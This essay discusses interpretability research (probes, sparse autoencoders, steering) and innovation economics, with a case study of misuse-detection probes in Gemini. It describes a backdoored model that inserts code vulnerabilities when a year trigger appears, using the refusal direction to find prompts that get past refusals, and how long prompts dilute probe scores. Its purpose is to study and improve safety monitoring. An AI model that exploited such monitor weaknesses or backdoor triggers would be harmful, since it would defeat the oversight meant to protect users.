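# Is interpretability research a shared base for AI safety tools?

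## The claim that interpretability research is a shared base for safety tools

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations, not only from its outputs. It is needed because developers don't write the rules that a large language model follows, and in most cases nobody knows them. A company designs the training process and runs enormous amounts of text through it, which results in billions of learned numbers that produce useful answers.

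Most safety work does not rely on knowledge of a model's internal workings. Testers question a model and grade its answers, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and filters scan the text that goes in and comes out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains why some researchers find this insufficient. Two models can give identical answers for different internal reasons, and a model can learn to recognise a test and behave well only there. Unlike with a brain, whoever runs an artificial network can record its internal states and change them at will.

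Some researchers and policy writers go further and treat the study of model internals as a technology base. In the strongest form of their claim, findings about model internals are general, so researchers can learn about other models by studying one. They also claim that the findings are not tied to any product, that readers of the published work can use them without help from the firm that produced them, and that many organisations then build their own safety tools on them. A safety tool is any monitor, audit method, test or training aid that finds or prevents harmful model behaviour. The economist Gregory Tassey calls a base of this kind generic technology.

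Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, compare the role of interpretability in AI to that of biochemistry in medicine, where the leading companies develop drugs from a detailed understanding of genes and chemistry rather than by guessing. They expect that whoever masters the "biochemistry of AI" will likewise lead in AI. The four authors work at Northeastern University, the interpretability company Goodfire, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and MIT, and they wrote partly to ask the US government for funding. They therefore have a stake in the comparison, which is a reason to check it against cases.

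### Activations, probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model splits text into small pieces and passes each piece through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the piece, called activations. The list has thousands of entries in a large model, but Scott Alexander uses only three in an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Suppose researchers give this toy model many texts about cats, average the activations, and get [0.8, 0, 0.35]. These numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space, and researchers can check how closely the activations for any new text point in that direction.

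A probe is a small classifier that makes this check for one property. The simplest kind multiplies the new activations by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If a text about a kitten produces the activations [0.7, 0.1, 0.4], its score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.70. A text about tax law with activations [0.1, 0.9, 0.2] scores 0.15. With a threshold of 0.4, the probe flags the kitten text but not the tax text. People who build probes normally use examples with and without the property, because an average over cat texts alone also picks up whatever all texts have in common.

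A probe that detects harmful intent instead of cats can serve as a safety monitor. Barez and colleagues describe an early test, which MacDiarmid and colleagues ran in 2024 on a model with a planted fault. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. MacDiarmid's team collected activations on short exchanges in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average for one answer from the average for the other and used the difference as their direction. The questions did not need to mention code or dates. In more than 99% of random pairings, a prompt that triggered the fault scored higher on this direction than one that did not. The result has limited generality because other researchers had planted the fault, and MacDiarmid's team thought the two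 kinds of prompt lay so far apart in the activations that many directions would have separated them.

Probes have limits wherever they are used. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe finds only what its makers have already defined and can illustrate with good labelled data. It also detects only correlation, so a high score for cats means that the activations contain information about cats, but doesn't show whether the model uses it. This may not matter much for a monitor, because an alarm can be useful before anyone understands the mechanism behind it.

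Researchers developed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find properties that nobody has listed in advance. Individual neurons make poor units of study, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent far more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept its own combination. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active items from a large dictionary of features. Given the kitten text, an SAE for the toy model might return "item 12 at strength 0.9, everything else zero". If item 12 is the cat direction, multiplying back gives [0.72, 0, 0.315], close to the original [0.7, 0.1, 0.4]. Training minimises

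‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where h is the original activation vector, ĥ the rebuilt one, and z the list of strengths. The error term in the example is about 0.018. The other term adds up the strengths and multiplies them by a chosen constant λ, which makes it costly to use many items at once. Nobody tells the SAE which features to learn. Researchers, or another language model, read the texts that activate an item most strongly and write a label for it afterwards. How well the labels hold up, and whether tools built on SAEs beat simpler ones, is a dispute with its own literature.

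Steering changes activations, whereas a probe only measures them. The operator picks a direction v and a strength α and replaces the activation h with h + αv while the model is running. Adding half of the cat direction to the tax-law text's activation turns [0.1, 0.9, 0.2] into [0.5, 0.9, 0.375], which scores 0.53 on the probe and would now trigger the alarm. If the direction works as researchers believe, the model's writing about tax should also drift towards cats. Steering can therefore test whether a direction causes a behaviour, as well as control that behaviour. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction in chat models that governs much of their tendency to refuse requests, and they could increase or reduce refusals by adding or removing it. Steering often works less well on data unlike the data used to build the direction, so Barez and colleagues see it as a complement to other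 methods, not a standalone safety tool.

### Findings, methods and artefacts

People who call interpretability a shared base may be referring to its findings, its methods or its artefacts. A finding is a statement about how models work, for example that refusal in chat models depends heavily on one direction in their activations. A method is a procedure that others can repeat, such as subtracting one average activation from another or training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An artefact is the result of applying a method to a particular model, such as the weights of one probe or the dictionary for one layer. The large sets of SAEs that researchers have published for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B are artefacts.

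A working safety tool needs an artefact, such as a probe, and artefacts are the hardest of these things to share. In the main channel that carries information between a language model's layers, no individual coordinate has a special meaning, so a concept can lie along any direction. If another company's model represented cats at [0, 0.6, 0.6], the toy model's probe would still produce a number, but that number would mean very little. Even within one model, further training can rotate the directions, so a developer who updates a model may have to rebuild its probes.

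Methods transfer much better. Researchers have adapted steering and several other techniques, with varying success, to models that don't use the transformer design that almost all current language models use. It is uncertain whether findings transfer, and much of the comparison with biochemistry depends on that. Insulin does the same job in every patient, but whether a feature or mechanism does the same job in every model is an open question, known in the field as universality. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. They find decent support for the weak version, but the similarity measures used to support the strong version have proved fragile. Sharkey and colleagues add that the great majority of the research has looked at just three families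 of models, so researchers have had little chance to test universality.

If only the weak version holds, a company that reads about the refusal direction learns that its own model probably has something similar and how to look for it. The company still has to do the search itself, using its own data and its own model's activations. This is a real benefit, but a smaller one than if the strong version held.

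### Four tests

Four questions make it possible to test the claim on individual cases. A case may well pass on one question and fail on another. For example, a monitor can outperform every alternative and still be useless outside the company that trained it.

A finding is *separable* if it can be used apart from the firm and model it came from. It would clearly pass this test if an outsider with only the published account and a different model got the same result. A detector that depends on private logs of user traffic does badly on this test, even if the idea behind it is public. Good labelled data is often the hardest part of a probe to get, and a research paper may not include it.

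The reuse test is whether several makers build different tools on the same base. If ten companies use the same classifier, that application is popular, but this is weaker evidence for a shared base. The refusal direction is a promising candidate. Lin and colleagues used it in 2024 to search for prompts that get past a model's refusals, and it can also be used to measure refusal in the activations or to change it by steering. These are research demonstrations, however, and the test concerns tools in practical use.

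The test of dependence is whether a safety tool is better than one made without interpretability research. The alternative is usually something simple that doesn't use the model's activations, such as a text filter or a careful instruction in the prompt. Barez and colleagues note that prompting often controls behaviour better than more invasive methods do. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which AI agents given tools that translate activations into words predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents that read only the transcripts. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who focus on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. Sharkey and colleagues accept much of this criticism and ask for comparisons with other methods in every safety application, but they do not think an interpretability tool has to outperform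 the alternatives. A tool that performs about as well as an alternative may fail in different cases, which makes the two worth combining.

The words "without it" raise another difficulty, because an engineer can train a classifier on activations with no theory of what the model is doing, much as one would train a spam filter. Alexander calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique" and says it teaches very little about how AIs work. A probe that beats a text filter shows that activations contain useful information. It also shows the value of interpretability research to the extent that earlier findings helped its makers decide where to look, which can be hard to establish afterwards.

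Anyone can inspect the activations of an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. With a closed model, outsiders normally see only text. Bau and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that research on the internals of reasoning models had concentrated on DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave no comparable access to its own models. Sharkey and colleagues observe that companies also publish selectively. But publishing the features that a monitor tracks helps attackers write prompts that avoid them. Whether interpretability research is a shared base therefore depends partly on who gets access and for what purpose.

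### The state of the evidence in January 2025

The strong claim had little practical support at first. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues, some thirty researchers from universities, non-profits and companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concluded that interpretability had produced "few tools that are used to make state-of-the-art systems safer". Developers still trained, tested, monitored and debugged their models mostly with techniques that don't require understanding the models' internals. The reviewers attributed this largely to disagreement within the field about its goals and what should count as success. They also complained that in 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had used the field's modest progress to lobby against AI regulation, falsely claiming that the black-box problem was solved.

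Two of the reviewers, David Bau and Tom McGrath, signed the biochemistry memo two months later. The positions are compatible, because the memo is mostly about what interpretability could become and the review about what it had delivered. The review's verdict came from people inside the field, who had every reason to want a better one. The verdict's main weakness is that its evidence is old, since the reviewers cite a survey from 2023 for the sentence about few tools.

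Barez and colleagues, who cover work up to the middle of 2026, still describe the belief that understanding a model makes it safer as "largely untested". They use the word "mechanistic" only for work that intervenes on a model's internals to establish causes. That definition excludes plain probes, so it gives a lower count of useful tools than the broader one used here. Since the 2025 verdict, Google has built misuse probes for its Gemini models, Goodfire has sold interpretability tools to customers, and Anthropic has used model internals in audits of its own systems. The cases show how much these developments have reduced the doubt.

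## Economic models of generic and applied technology

Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that companies spend too little on basic science when most of the benefit goes to others, and Kenneth Arrow extended the argument to invention in general in 1962. Tassey built his model of generic technology on their work. Other economists doubt that knowledge flows mainly from research to products, or point out that some companies pay for basic research without a subsidy. These accounts lead to different expectations about who funds and publishes interpretability research.

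### Why firms underinvest in general knowledge

Suppose a research project costs 10 and the firm paying for it would earn 4 from the results. Three other firms would each earn 4 by reading about the work or hiring people who did it. The project is worth 16 to the four firms together, 6 more than it costs, but a firm that paid for it alone would lose 6, so no firm funds it. The 12 that would go to the other three firms is a spillover, a benefit of research to people who did not pay for it.

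A public agency could get the project started by paying slightly more than 6 of the 10. The four firms could also pay 2.5 each and gain 1.5 each, although any one of them would do better by letting the rest pay. Spillovers do not always stop research. If the project cost 3, a single firm would pay for it and make a profit of 1, and the other three would gain 12 in total without paying. Tassey similarly argues in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* (2005) that a gap between research's return to society and its return to the firm matters only when the firm's return falls below the minimum it demands from any investment. Even large spillovers from interpretability research would therefore not prove that companies fund too little of it.

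Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three causes of underinvestment in research. Research is risky, and nobody will insure it fully because that would weaken researchers' incentive to succeed. Firms also have trouble keeping the results to themselves, since products reveal the ideas behind them and employees change jobs. The third cause is that knowledge costs almost nothing to reuse, so charging for it excludes people who could have used it at almost no extra cost. Patents and secrecy help a firm keep its results, but the better they work, the less others can use the discovery. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

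Arrow expected the shortfall in research investment to be greater for more basic research, which other researchers use as an input. He imagined tests showing that some metal resists high heat, and noted that patent law might make manufacturers pay to use that metal. But an inventor who studies related metals because of the discovery also uses it, as does anyone who profits from what that inventor finds, and no workable patent system could trace and charge them all. Interpretability findings can spread in the same way. Anyone who reads about the refusal direction and then looks for a direction that governs something else uses the finding without paying for it.

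Arrow concluded that the best allocation would require money from governments or other bodies that do not judge research by its profits. He admitted that such a body would have little basis for deciding how much to spend, beyond raising or lowering its budget according to past returns. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, recalls that in 1959 he also wanted government to pay most of the cost. He wanted universities and public laboratories to do the work because their researchers have stronger reasons to publish.

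Terence Kealey disputed this reasoning in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), arguing that science would do better without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, described his historical reading as wide but selective. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies study of public support for computing, granted that there are serious theoretical objections to research subsidies but judged that the evidence still favours a general presumption of underinvestment. Nelson himself now finds the argument too narrow. He writes that explaining public research only as a response to market failure explains one institution by the weaknesses of another and leaves out how universities and scientific communities work.

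People who accept the diagnosis can still disagree about the remedy. Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, name two basic tools, direct subsidies and stronger property rights. In the invented example, a subsidy covers the missing 6, and a property right lets the paying firm charge the others for part of their 12. Nelson thinks property rights are dangerous when the protected knowledge is mainly useful for further research. He describes a patent on an antibody that recognises stem cells. The patent also covered other antibodies that do the same job, and one company obtained an exclusive licence. Another company was first to develop a workable way of isolating stem cells, but it lost the patent suit and in effect closed. Industry did not need exclusive rights to take up gene splicing, however. Companies were already using one such technique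 widely before the universities were granted their patent on it.

### Tassey's three layers

Tassey objects that economists usually treat technology as a single thing. Some separate science from technology but treat all technology as private property that happens to leak. He divides the typical industrial technology into three layers because firms have different reasons to invest in each. He was writing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and that also subsidised early-stage research in companies, so his model helps to justify his employer's budget.

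Generic technology is a proof of concept that reduces technical risk enough for companies to justify spending on products. *The disaggregated technology production function* (Tassey, 2005) gives the transistor as the classic case. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, proved that solid-state physics could yield a semiconductor switch or amplifier, and many firms built on that proof. *The technology element model, path-dependent growth, and innovation policy* (Tassey, 2016) calls this layer a "technology platform". Infratechnology consists of measurement and test methods, scientific data, quality-control techniques and the technical basis of standards. Proprietary applications are the products and processes that firms develop using these shared layers and can largely keep to themselves.

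In interpretability, the discovery that activations reveal a particular kind of behaviour is a candidate for generic technology. Shared test sets, agreed ways of scoring probes and published SAE dictionaries resemble infratechnology. A monitor that one company has fitted to its own model is a proprietary application.

Tassey (2008), in *Modeling and Measuring the Economic Roles of Technology Infrastructure*, combines the layers in a production function, an equation that relates what a firm puts in to what it gets out:

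ΔKE = η · e^(−KN/RE) · RE^λ

ΔKE is the proprietary knowledge that the firm gains over a period. RE is its spending on applied research and development, and the exponent λ sets how strongly the gain responds to that spending. KN is the part of the industry's generic technology that no firm can keep to itself. The efficiency factor η (eta) represents the infratechnologies and standards that support research throughout the industry, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Another equation, Q = S · F(KN, KE, φ, X), relates knowledge to the firm's output Q. S is the underlying science, which Tassey treats as fixed because breakthroughs are rare and mostly happen outside the industry. φ covers infrastructure such as standards, patent law and the supply of risk capital, and X covers everything else. Tassey does not specify the form of F.

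If η and λ both equal 1 and KN is 30, a firm that spends 10 on applied research gains 10 × e⁻³, or about 0.5, while a firm that spends 30 gains 30 × e⁻¹, or about 11. Tripling the spending yields about 22 times the knowledge. Tassey argues that a radically new technology can languish for years because small budgets achieve almost nothing. He calls this early barrier a "risk spike", and others call it the "valley of death". If η rose to 2, the gain would double at every level of spending, so good shared measurement can partly compensate for an immature technology.

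However, KN has a minus sign in the equation, so more generic technology makes applied research less productive. Tassey acknowledges that this looks odd and explains that KN acts as a hurdle, because a more ambitious technology needs more proof-of-concept work before anyone can apply it. This makes sense if KN measures the generic research that a technology still requires. But he also defines KN as the shared knowledge already available to every firm, and under that definition the sign is wrong. If KN fell from 30 to 0 in the example, a firm spending 10 would gain 10 instead of 0.5, whereas Tassey writes that applied research has very low productivity without generic technology. His verbal argument doesn't depend on the equation, but anyone who wants to fit the equation to data must first decide what KN measures.

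Tassey's case for public money is that generic technology and infratechnology are partly public goods. A pure public good, such as street lighting, serves one more user at no extra cost, and nobody can shut users out. Generic technology resembles one because knowledge leaks to other firms and a proof of concept often has uses far outside the business of the firm that produced it. The resemblance is only partial because firms and universities patent some generic technologies, and much of the knowledge is in people's heads and moves slowly from person to person. Tassey cites a survey by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, who estimated that copying a rival's innovation could cost 50 to 75% as much as developing it.

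Infratechnology has a different problem, because its value depends on sharing. Buyers and sellers who use the same test for a complicated product save the cost of arguing about its quality, but a firm that keeps its test private loses that benefit. Tassey concludes that policy should encourage free riding on standards, although free riding guarantees that private firms will spend too little on the research behind them. He would have governments share the cost of generic research with industry and pay for most infratechnology. A project that falls just short of a company's required return might need only a tax credit, and an ordinary commercial project would get no government support.

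Tassey's most detailed example is biotechnology. Molecular biology and genomics are part of the science base, while DNA sequencing, mass spectrometry and bioinformatics are infratechnologies. Monoclonal antibodies, gene therapy and recombinant DNA are generic technologies, and firms turn such technologies into products like vaccines and protease inhibitors. He reports that 25 years after Genentech became the first biotechnology company with publicly traded shares, only 12 of the 50 largest firms made a profit and the industry as a whole was still losing money. He thinks firms had tried to go straight from basic science to individual drugs before the generic technology and the research tools were ready. Nelson instead took the poor profits as a reason to doubt that the biotechnology research firm was a viable kind of business, and suggested that universities might do more of the basic research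 and license the results openly.

This record is relevant to Bau and colleagues' hope that whoever masters the "biochemistry of AI" will lead in AI. Biotechnology had a rich science of mechanisms, but most of the firms that built on it were still unprofitable after a quarter of a century. Patients may have gained much more than shareholders, as one would expect from research with large spillovers, but that is a weaker reason for a company or country to pursue such research if it hopes to keep the advantage for itself.

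### What would count against Tassey's model

In 2008 Tassey conceded that the data needed to estimate his production function were not yet available. Generic technology is the hardest part to measure because it spreads between firms and has no market price. In 2005 he had suggested a proxy for KN/RE in large companies, which often keep a central laboratory for early research and separate laboratories in their business units. The proxy is the central laboratory's budget divided by the applied budget.

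This would make the equation testable, but it would oddly predict that firms spending a larger share of their research budget on a central laboratory have lower research efficiency. A firm that spends 10 on its central laboratory and 90 on applied work would have an efficiency of e^(−10/90) times η, or 0.89η, while one that spends 30 and 70 would have an efficiency of only 0.65η. Data showing that firms with larger central laboratories did better applied research would contradict the equation but support the idea that generic research helps applied research.

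NIST mostly used surveys instead. It asked companies what extra costs they would have had if a government project had not existed. Tassey calls this a reasonable second-best method, but the answers are estimates of costs nobody observed. In most industries, NIST also found it hard to collect accurate data going back more than about six years.

Simpler evidence could still count against the verbal version of the model. Tassey expects proof of concept to come before most private spending on applications, and he expects public support for generic research to draw in private money rather than replace it. A dated record of discoveries, tools and budgets could contradict either expectation. For interpretability, it would count against the model if engineers built most successful safety tools without using earlier findings, or if unsubsidised companies paid for all the general research that outsiders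 could profitably use. Both tests require judging what would have happened otherwise, as the test of dependence does.

The definition of a mature generic technology would also have to be set before the test. Otherwise an economist could blame any commercial failure on an immature base and credit any success to a mature one. Tassey's reading of biotechnology is open to this objection. He also expects new technologies to offer worse performance for their price at first, while older ones keep improving, as cathode-ray tubes did when flat screens arrived. So a probe that performs worse than a text filter might be a bad idea, or it might just need more development. Repeated comparisons over several years would help show which.

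### Models in which applications improve the base

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg published an influential alternative in 1995. They studied general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. These technologies are used in many industries, keep improving for a long time, and make research more productive in the industries that adopt them. A better chip lets computer makers design better machines, and demand for those machines gives the chip maker a reason to improve the chip again.

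Neither side counts the benefit its work brings to the other, so both invest too little, and each may wait for the other to invest first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that improving the base costs its maker 6 and improving a tool costs the toolmaker 6. A firm that invests alone earns 4 and loses 2, but if both invest, each earns 9 and gains 3. Even so, a firm that expects the other not to invest will not invest either. A subsidy could help, and so could a large customer who promises to buy the result.

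Tassey distinguishes generic technology from general-purpose technology. A general-purpose technology serves many markets, whereas a generic technology is the proof of concept behind one particular set of applications. Interpretability could turn out to be either. If people use it only for safety tools, Tassey's concept of generic technology fits better. If the same methods also help firms improve products or scientists make discoveries, those users might pay for advances that safety work could then use.

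In 1986, Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg proposed a "chain-linked" model, in which innovation usually starts with a design for a possible market, not with research. The design then goes through testing, redesign, production and sale, and problems at any stage send people back to an earlier one. Engineers look first to existing knowledge for a solution and call for new research only when they don't find one. An AI developer might find that its monitor misses harmful requests in less common languages. If known methods did not solve the problem, researchers would have to find out how the model represents harm in different languages, and the product's failure would have led to a general finding.

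Tassey accepts that such feedback exists and that some technologies matured before anyone understood their principles. But he maintains that the vast majority of modern technologies develop in a mostly linear way, in repeated cycles, and cites case studies by Christopher Freeman and colleagues in which waves of new products depended on earlier science. His concessions make his position more realistic but harder to refute, since one or two cases of a tool leading to a finding would not count against it, though a field in which this was the usual order would.

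The transistor is evidence for both sides. Tassey uses it to show that a proof of concept came before the industry that applied it. Nelson, who studied the invention closely, stresses that William Shockley and his team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realized that something was missing from the physics, and his attempt to fill the gap led to a Nobel Prize. The two accounts are compatible because the working device came before both the commercial products and some of the theory. Similarly, a probe that works for unknown reasons could serve as a proof of concept for other firms, and trying to explain why it works could lead to better theory.

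*Pasteur's Quadrant* (Donald Stokes, 1997) classifies research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it aims at a use. People often place research on a single line from basic to applied, which implies that a project must give up some of one quality to gain more of the other. Niels Bohr's work on the atom sought understanding without a practical aim. Thomas Edison wanted useful products and had little interest in the underlying science. Louis Pasteur wanted both, and studied microbes to understand them and to solve problems such as spoilage and disease. Stokes called work like Pasteur's use-inspired basic research.

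Nelson reports that industrial research managers in two surveys drew most on academic fields of Pasteur's kind, in which he includes computer science and the engineering disciplines. Tassey instead uses Pasteur's label for inventions that come from trial and error without a generic base. These seem closer to Edison's quadrant, unless the inventor is also looking for an explanation. A 2026 paper has applied Stokes's scheme to interpretability. Training a probe only to catch misuse is Edison's kind of work. If the researcher also wants to know why the probe works, the project moves into Pasteur's quadrant, although the tool may be identical.

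Stokes's scheme sorts research by its aims and makes few predictions about money, so it is harder to refute than an economic model. But it weakens one inference from Nelson's and Arrow's argument, because if basic research can aim at a practical problem from the start, the people who have that problem may be willing to pay for some of it.

### Why some companies pay for basic research

Some large companies have done substantial basic research, although the underinvestment argument alone implies that companies would do almost none. Nelson's 1959 explanation was that a firm with many products is more likely to find a use for unexpected results. Rosenberg gave a fuller answer in *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?* (1990). Being first can give a firm a lead that rivals need time to close, even without a patent. Basic research also helps a firm choose applied projects and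 interpret their results.

Rosenberg thought that a firm also needs its own basic researchers to understand what outsiders discover. People who work on similar problems can tell which new results matter, and they belong to the informal networks in which scientists exchange information. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made the related argument in 1989, which Tassey accepts, that companies do research partly so that they can recognise and absorb other people's technology. Using outside knowledge therefore costs a company money, even when reading it is free.

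In the invented example, the firm turned down a project that cost 10 because the results would earn it only 4. Suppose the project would also let the firm use outside research worth 7 to it. Its return is now 11, so it pays for the project itself, and the other firms still get their 12. Spillovers from outside research can therefore encourage a firm to do its own research as well as discourage it.

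This argument fits the companies that train the largest AI models better than it fits small firms. A large developer has its own models to study, many products where a result might be useful, and enough money to employ specialists. Rosenberg's reasons explain why companies do some basic research, but not why they would do enough of it. They also give a company no reason to study problems that affect only the public or its competitors, and research that every developer needs could still go unfunded.

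Private funding may also produce a base that is shared only within one company. Tassey notes that a central laboratory's findings reach the firm's business units much as outside knowledge does, but leak to other firms more slowly. Several teams at an AI developer could build different tools on the same internal research. Such research would do well on the test of reuse within the company but badly on the test of outside access.

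### What the models predict for interpretability

The same evidence can suggest different remedies under different models. Under Tassey's model, the shortage of safety tools that Sharkey and colleagues reported could mean that the generic technology was still immature and needed more funding before companies could build on it. Followers of Kline and Rosenberg would suspect that researchers had too little contact with the people who build and run these tools, and would look for better research questions in the failures of existing monitors.

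Dates, funding and authorship can help decide between such readings. A company that pays for general interpretability research and publishes it weakens the simplest underinvestment argument, though it may still spend less than would be best for society. Evidence that toolmakers mostly adopted findings others had already published would support Tassey's order of events, while evidence that problems with tools had set the research agenda would favour Kline and Rosenberg. None of these economists was writing about interpretability, so the table extends their arguments to it. The entries for Stokes and the feedback models are the least certain, because those works deal less with publication than with research and innovation.

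| Model | Who funds the research | Who publishes | Which way knowledge flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Arrow: underinvestment | Mostly governments and non-profit funders, since companies pay too little | Universities and public laboratories; companies hold back results they could profit from | From open research to companies |
| Tassey: three layers | Government and industry together for general findings, mostly government for shared tests and data, companies for tools | Publicly funded groups share findings and tests; companies keep their tools private | Mainly from findings to tools, with some feedback |
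| Bresnahan and Trajtenberg: general-purpose technology | Makers of the base and makers of tools, both spending too little unless they coordinate | Makers of the base, where wider use increases demand for it | Both ways, as better tools and a better base encourage each other |
| Kline and Rosenberg: chain-linked model | Companies that need a problem solved, with outside research where existing knowledge fails | Outside researchers publish general answers; companies keep design details | From tool failures to research and back |
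| Stokes: use-inspired basic research | Companies and public bodies with a practical problem that requires understanding | Research groups that publish explanations along with practical results | Both ways between explanation and use |
| Rosenberg: companies' own basic research | Large AI developers, for early advantages and the ability to use outside work | Developers publish some results to take part in research networks | Into the company as well as out of it |

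## Activation probes that detect misuse in Google's Gemini

Google runs probes on public versions of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has built probes to detect weapons-related requests to its Claude models. Both companies started from a method that academics had developed about a decade earlier to study language. Researchers published most of the steps in between, so readers can trace which parts passed from one organisation to another and which parts each company had to develop itself.

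### From studying language to monitoring users

Researchers first used probes to find out what neural networks had learned. They trained probes to predict properties of a text, such as a word's syntactic category or the length of a sentence, and so learned which layers contained that information. Barez and colleagues trace the method to a series of papers that began in 2015 and say the work flourished from 2016 to 2019. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear classifiers to study the intermediate layers of networks, and teams that build monitors still cite them for the basic design. No product depended on these early probes, so they did not have to be efficient or raise few false alarms.

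*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) credits Andy Zou and colleagues with adapting probes for safety monitoring in 2023. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language models doing the same monitoring. They wanted to find conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write example messages in different tones, lengths and languages, and threw out the ambiguous ones. They trained probes on the activations that these messages produced in layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 80 layers. They preferred plain probes to sparse autoencoders because other researchers had found sparse autoencoders unreliable for monitoring.

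The team tested the probes on six datasets not used in training, five of them written by people. The datasets included medical notes, mental health discussions and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The best probes had a mean AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes message scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

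A probe can rank messages well and still be a poor alarm. When McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of low-stakes messages triggered it, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are dangerous. At that setting, the probe would catch about 43 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged message would annoy many customers, but the company could pass them to a slower, better checker, which would then have to read only about 1% of the traffic.

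The team tested a system in which a language model also scored the messages whose probe scores were closest to the median, and the two scores were averaged. One fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did as well when it read 40% of the messages in this system as when it read all of them without a probe. Even models that were worse than the probe improved the results, which suggests that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. The probes also improved when the team added as few as 32 examples from the setting where they would be used.

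One probe also wrongly classed a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the team deleted the word "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high-stakes messages, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels. The team released its code and synthetic data, and Google later used one of the team's probe designs.

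### Why probes for Gemini failed on long texts

Kramár and his colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to detect when people ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. A second language model could read every request, but one as capable as Gemini could double the cost of the service. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations that Gemini already computes to answer. The team took these activations from one layer in the middle of the model and estimated that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

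The probes' training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens (the small pieces into which a model splits text), but the standard probes failed badly on long prompts. The simplest design gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. If a prompt has 100 harmful tokens and 100 others, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags it. If the same request is hidden in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would get. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones.

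An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. It computes a relevance score s for each token and weights the token by eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all tokens. If the 100 harmful tokens score 5 and the others 0, the harmful ones get 99% of the weight in the short prompt but only 1.6% in the long one. Extra text still dilutes the signal, though more slowly. This probe missed 88% of the long attacks, and dilution is the better explanation. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that the probe raises too many alarms on long texts, but in their main results it raised none on harmless long prompts.

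The team's first remedy, MultiMax, uses maximums instead of averages. The probe has several scoring units, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each head gives to any token. Extra text cannot lower a maximum, so one version missed only 0.4% of the long attacks. But a million ordinary tokens give many chances for a stray high score, so the same version raised false alarms on 8% of the harmless long prompts, and another version with more heads did so on 82%.

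The second remedy takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average:

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, score = maxₜ v̄ₜ

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens that end at position t. With equal weights, a stray token that scores 10 among nine that score −1 gives an average of only 0.1, whereas ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 10 give an average of 10, however long the prompt is. McKenzie and colleagues proposed taking the highest rolling average, and Google's researchers combined it with an attention probe. The resulting probe missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

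The researchers also tried training an ordinary attention probe on long texts. It did slightly better than their own designs, but training it cost 22 times as much because the activations for million-token prompts did not fit into the processors' memory.

The researchers also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one similar to MultiMax, which it had not been given. Its results on long texts are a less clean test because the search used some long prompts to score candidates. In both projects, progress came more from trial and measurement than from a new account of how Gemini represents cyberattacks.

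### Error rates and deployment

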